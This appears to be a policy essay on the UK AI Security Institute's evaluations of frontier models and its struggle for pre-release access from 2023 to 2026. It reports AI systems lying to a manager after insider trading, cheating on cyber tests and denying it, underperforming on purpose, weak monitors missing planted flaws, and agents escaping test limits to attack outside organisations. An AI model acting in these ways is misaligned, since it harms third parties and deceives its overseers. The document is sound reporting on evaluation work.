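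Much of this was out of date within eighteen months. According to the December 2025 report, the success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5 per cent in late 2023 to over 40 per cent by mid-2025. The best models completed half of the apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from less than 9 per cent. They had also improved at simplified versions of the tasks an agent would need to complete to copy itself online, such as passing identity checks and buying computing power, which are similar to the practical steps METR's agent had failed at. Models still struggled to complete long sequences of steps. In one cyber range, a simulated network that an agent has to break into stage by stage, success rates were still low at the second and third of nine stages.

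A few months later, in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an entire range, a small and weakly defended company network called The Last Ones. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range in 3 of 10.

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and that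 its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest run took the five hours given in the headline. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

As in 2024, the test conditions limit what the results show. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The model's twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence of reliability, but only on that one network.

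Testing with the safeguards switched off has practical relevance because people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. In July 2026 the institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on its cyber tests. If that gap holds, an open-weight model with this level of ability could be available in the first half of 2027. Of the 2024 findings, later tests have most clearly overturned the one that agents cannot complete an attack unaided.

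### Agents that deceive

The other main autonomy demonstration was about honesty. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, built a simple text simulation in which a language model managed a fictional company's share portfolio. Simulated colleagues told the model that the company was close to bankruptcy, then gave it an inside tip about a merger. Although the model knew that insider trading was illegal, it bought the shares 70 per cent of the time. When its manager asked whether it had known about the merger, it often lied, after reasoning in a private notepad that it was better not to admit having known.

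The result is important because nobody had told the model to lie. But the researchers had designed the pressure and the temptation, so the 70 per cent rate applies only to one staged scenario. The institute called it "a demo of a single example" and said it supported no conclusion about real use. The institute also described a small experiment by Redwood Research in which a weaker model checked a stronger one's code and missed about half of the planted flaws.

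For the December 2025 report, the institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found no model that reasoned openly about doing so, though a few identified the tests as tests and behaved differently. The search relied on an automated monitor, which could miss a model that deliberately underperformed without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

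The July 2026 findings on cheating were more worrying. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated on the institute's cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. This resembles the broken rule and denial that Apollo saw, but the institute's tasks involved no invented bankruptcy or inside tip.

Two weeks later, agents acted against real people and organisations during testing. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the models were from Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute had given them internet access to mirror the tools a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs they went beyond their task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software or services they rely on. In 2023 METR's agent had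 failed to phish a volunteer it was told to attack, but by 2026 agents were targeting outsiders without being told to.

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering its test design, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In the meantime, it had found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

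Apollo's basic finding, that a model can break rules and hide it without being told to, has therefore held up well. How often this happens in ordinary work is still unknown. The 2026 evidence comes mostly from cyber tests, in which the agent is told to break into something, so any rate measured there may not apply to an agent managing investments.

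## Access to unreleased models, from the February 2024 complaints to 2026

The institute can test a model before release only if the developer grants early access, which no British law requires. In February 2024 Hogarth wrote as if the companies had already agreed to grant it. Their actual promise is less clear, because several versions of it exist and the strongest come from politicians.

### What the companies promised in 2023

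The first promise of access dates from May 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME, each agreed to let the government's new taskforce test its latest models before release. In a speech that June, Sunak said the leading companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". Officials had agreed the wording with the companies but not the technical details. The wording did not clearly require access before release, since a company could arguably give "priority" access on the day it launched a model.

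The fullest published text on access to unreleased models is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement from the last day of the Bletchley summit. It lists ten companies, or nine if Google and Google DeepMind count as one. The companies recognised the importance of working with governments to test the next generation of models, and acknowledged that models should be tested for harmful abilities before and after deployment. But no company promised any particular government access to a particular model. The statement sets no deadline, minimum testing period or consequence for refusing access, and it does not describe the access a tester would get.

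It also made governments responsible for ensuring that outside evaluations took place for models "developed within their countries". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are American, so on a plain reading the United States would arrange the tests of their models and share the results with countries where the models were in use. Another clause preserved each government's responsibility to protect its own citizens but did not mention access. The British institute therefore relied mainly on goodwill to test American models before release.

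The UK government described the outcome more boldly in a press release from the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. In it, Sunak announced a "historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models together before and after release. Axios called the agreement "non-binding" in *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023). Australia's deputy prime minister, quoted in the same press release as Sunak, warned that voluntary commitments would not be meaningful without more accountability.

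The promise became more specific with repetition. Hogarth wrote in February 2024 that "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". By May, Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, was saying that "developers would submit new models to the AI Safety Institute", according to UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance*. Hogarth's version is a fair summary of a principle, although the statement gave governments the task of seeing that tests happened rather than running them. Clark's version goes well beyond the published text, but the companies may have promised more in private.

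### Negotiating the terms of access

After Sunak's speech in June 2023, officials asked the companies for their model weights. The companies refused, TIME reported, because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments, including undemocratic ones, would then want them too. Officials soon realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake. They also concluded that keeping the companies cooperative mattered more than pressing them, since the taskforce could do nothing without their models.

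The institute lost little in the short term by not having the weights of frontier models, because in January 2025 it still lacked the infrastructure and the right expertise to examine them. But Irving, then its chief scientist, told TIME that ruling out dangerous behaviour with more confidence would take further experiments, some of which only the companies could run, given the level of access the institute then had. He said the institute would ask for weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

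The two sides also had to agree on privacy, because some researchers feared that a company able to watch the tests on its own servers could adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. The companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. In return, the testers agreed not to enter classified information. They would ask about a harmless virus, reasoning that a model able to give detailed experimental advice about it could do the same for a dangerous one.

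This compromise was workable but had a weakness on each side. An outside tester can't easily check that a company keeps no logs, and a harmless virus is a good substitute only when the difficulty lies in general laboratory skill rather than in facts about one dangerous organism. However, the institute has sometimes had more access than an ordinary customer. For example, it tested GPT-6 Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off.

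### The complaints of February 2024

The institute published its two documents while others were questioning the government's whole approach. In a report on large language models published on 2 February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee complained that policy had shifted too far towards high-stakes safety. It wanted more attention to nearer-term risks and AI's opportunities. In a reply dated 17 April, the technology secretary, Donelan (2024), agreed that AI was bringing significant change.

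On 6 February, the day after the progress report, the UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in which it decided against immediate binding rules for developers of the most capable models. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to AI White Paper*, the government thought voluntary measures were useful for present risks but expected that every country would eventually want targeted mandatory ones. The institute would therefore have to keep relying on the companies' consent.

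The Financial Times reported that week that the companies were growing impatient, and Gale (2024) summarised its report in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*. Unnamed people familiar with the process said the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. The companies also wanted the institute to work faster, and pointed out that no law obliged them to change or delay a product because of its findings.

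A government spokesperson replied that testing was already under way, that the institute would share findings with developers "as appropriate", and that ministers would expect companies to act on any risks before launch. This partly answered the question about faults, though the spokesperson described no procedure for handling them. The spokesperson did not address how long the tests would take. The companies had a commercial interest in short tests, but the question was fair, since a delay of several weeks hurts a company whose competitors are about to release their own models. The institute answered publicly in October 2024, when it described levels of testing that took from a few days to several weeks.

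Gale also wrote that the companies had agreed in November to potentially change their software if the institute found faults. In the published Bletchley statement, developers accepted responsibility for safety testing in general, including the technical means of reducing risks, but they did not agree to act on a government tester's findings.

### A disputed report and a question in Parliament

On 17 April 2024, Greg Clark asked in the Commons whether the institute had been given access to the new models that developers were about to release, and whether developers had made changes when the institute asked for them (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2024). Donelan answered neither question directly. She said the institute was the first in the world to test models both before and after deployment, but would not name any because the information was "highly commercially sensitive".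 On changes, she said only that the government expected "relevant action" where risks came to light.

Two days later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had allowed pre-release testing, of its Gemini model, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to give access to unreleased models. The article gave some of the companies' reasons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, liked the idea of pre-deployment testing but thought it very hard to put into practice. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to having to satisfy a different tester in every country and said that Meta dealt mainly with the US institute.

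A participant in an online forum wrote that people at the institute, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had privately called the article very wrong. In their account, DeepMind was not the only company sharing models early, but secrecy about unreleased products made it hard to say more. This is second-hand and unconfirmed, and it includes no model or date that anyone could check. It is not implausible, because a company could have begun sharing a model that spring without announcing it.

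The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, chaired by Clark, wrote in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) that the reported lack of access, if true, would undermine the institute's mission and its ability to build public trust. The committee asked the government to list the models it had tested before release, summarise the findings, and state whether developers had made changes or declined to. It also asked which models the institute had been unable to access, and asked the government to name any developer that had refused access and give that developer's justification.

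The committee published the reply, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after its report. It came from a Labour government, as there had been an election in the meantime. According to Whittaker's *Governance of AI*, a lawyer's summary of the reply, the government said that the institute was working with several developers but that it could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive. Fourteen months after Sunak had announced a historic agreement, the institute was still working to secure access agreements for testing before and after deployment, according to *Governance of AI* by Wiggin, another law firm.

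Commercial sensitivity is a good reason not to discuss a product before its launch, when even its existence may be secret, but a much weaker reason not to name it afterwards. By January 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed pre-release tests by the institute in documents accompanying their launches.

### Which models the institute tested before release

A week after the government's reply, TIME reported that the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch. The table also lists two models that the institute reportedly did not test before launch.

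| Model | Public release | UK test before release? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | February 2024 | Yes | Three unnamed people who spoke to TIME |
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | No | Politico's April 2024 report |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Yes | Anthropic's launch documents |
| o1 | Late 2024 | Yes | OpenAI's launch documents |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | No | TIME's reporting in August 2025 |

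Hogarth wrote on 5 February 2024 that pre-deployment testing had started. Google released Gemini Ultra to the public on 8 February. If the institute tested it before release, as TIME's sources said, testing had almost certainly begun by the time Hogarth's report came out, so his claim holds up for at least one model. There is less support for his plural reference to models from leading companies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 came out months later, and nobody has publicly identified a second model that the institute was testing before release that February.

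This evidence also fits Politico's April report, which named Gemini as the one exception. Hogarth said that testing had begun, while Politico reported that most of the leading companies were not yet taking part, so both could have been right. By the end of 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI were also taking part.

Clark's other question, whether companies changed their models, is harder to answer. TIME noted that the institute often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings, citing security and intellectual property. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute's pre-deployment evaluations have since identified dozens of vulnerabilities. This suggests that the access was of practical use, though it does not show that companies fixed the vulnerabilities.

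The institute said it had tested over 30 models by October 2025, nearly double the figure of a year earlier. The total includes tests done after release as well as before, so it measures the institute's output rather than the access it got from companies.

Google DeepMind was the first company known to give the institute early access, but it did not let the institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its commitments, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). Sixteen developers had made these commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The lawmakers' main complaint was that Google had released the model without key safety information.

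Under the Seoul commitments, companies would report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and disclose whether outside bodies such as government institutes had taken part in testing. As described, the commitments allowed a company to leave the institute out if it said so. The letter therefore had a stronger case about Google's failure to publish than it would have had about access.

### The promised law

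Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation for the most powerful models. A minister repeated the promise in February 2025, saying the government would place "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In its January reply to the Commons committee, the government had also promised legislation to put the institute on a statutory footing. Whittaker expected a consultation in the spring of 2025.

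A statutory footing would not necessarily have solved the access problem, because the institute could exist in law without the power to demand a model. The law firm Wiggin summarised the plan as strengthening the institute's role in leading voluntary collaboration with developers. Irving had described to TIME how lacking that power affected the institute, which wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies and had little choice in a purely voluntary system.

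By 2026 ministers were describing their plans differently. When asked in the Commons how the government would ensure responsible development, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, listed the institute, a wider industry of firms that check AI systems, and "robust regulation at the point of use". Such rules apply to whoever uses AI, for example in a bank or a hospital, and would not give the institute early access to a model.

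Two Commons committees pressed Narayan on the subject that September, after his promotion to minister for AI. Chi Onwurah, who had succeeded Greg Clark as chair of the science committee, set out her concerns in a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She cited a July incident in which OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, and asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. She also questioned the appointment of Matt Clifford, formerly Sunak's representative for the Bletchley summit, to a global lobbying role at Anthropic while he remained chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency.

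The business committee wrote on 16 September about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and enclosed an article he had written for The Times. The reply itself contained no commitment to legislate and did not mention access to models.

### The White House's request in September 2026

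The next day, 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. Neither company had responded to his questions when he published. He also wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

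If that account is right, the institute lost its chance to test those models before the public could use them. A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies", and said it had been US policy for every new frontier model. Such a policy is hard to reconcile with the institute's record of early access, but it is close to the Bletchley statement, which gave each government responsibility for models developed in its own country.

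Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. They conclude that the institute can no longer count on privileged access, and propose that it do more work that doesn't depend on it, such as supporting British testing firms and researching ways to verify and trace what AI agents do. That would make the institute less vulnerable to a decision in Washington, but it would not replace early testing, because people may already be exploiting a weakness that is found after release.

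On 13 October, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on matters including how they worked with the institute (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). In its November report, the committee listed ten critical gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

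Parliament could require early testing by law, for instance as a condition of offering a model in Britain. Such a law would help most against a company that preferred not to cooperate, as Google DeepMind may have done with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It would help less in a case like that of September 2026, when a company would have faced a legal duty in Britain and a contrary request from its own government. The committee acknowledged that most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Companies might also respond by releasing their models later in Britain, or not at all.

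On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for AI safety to a committee of MPs. One was independent verification, with outside experts checking how developers manage risks and "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Experts inside a company might be able to run some of the experiments that Irving had said were possible only there. Burnham offered the principles as the start of a conversation ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. When Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, asked whether the companies would accept them, Burnham said he had spoken to the leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry now thought intervention was needed.
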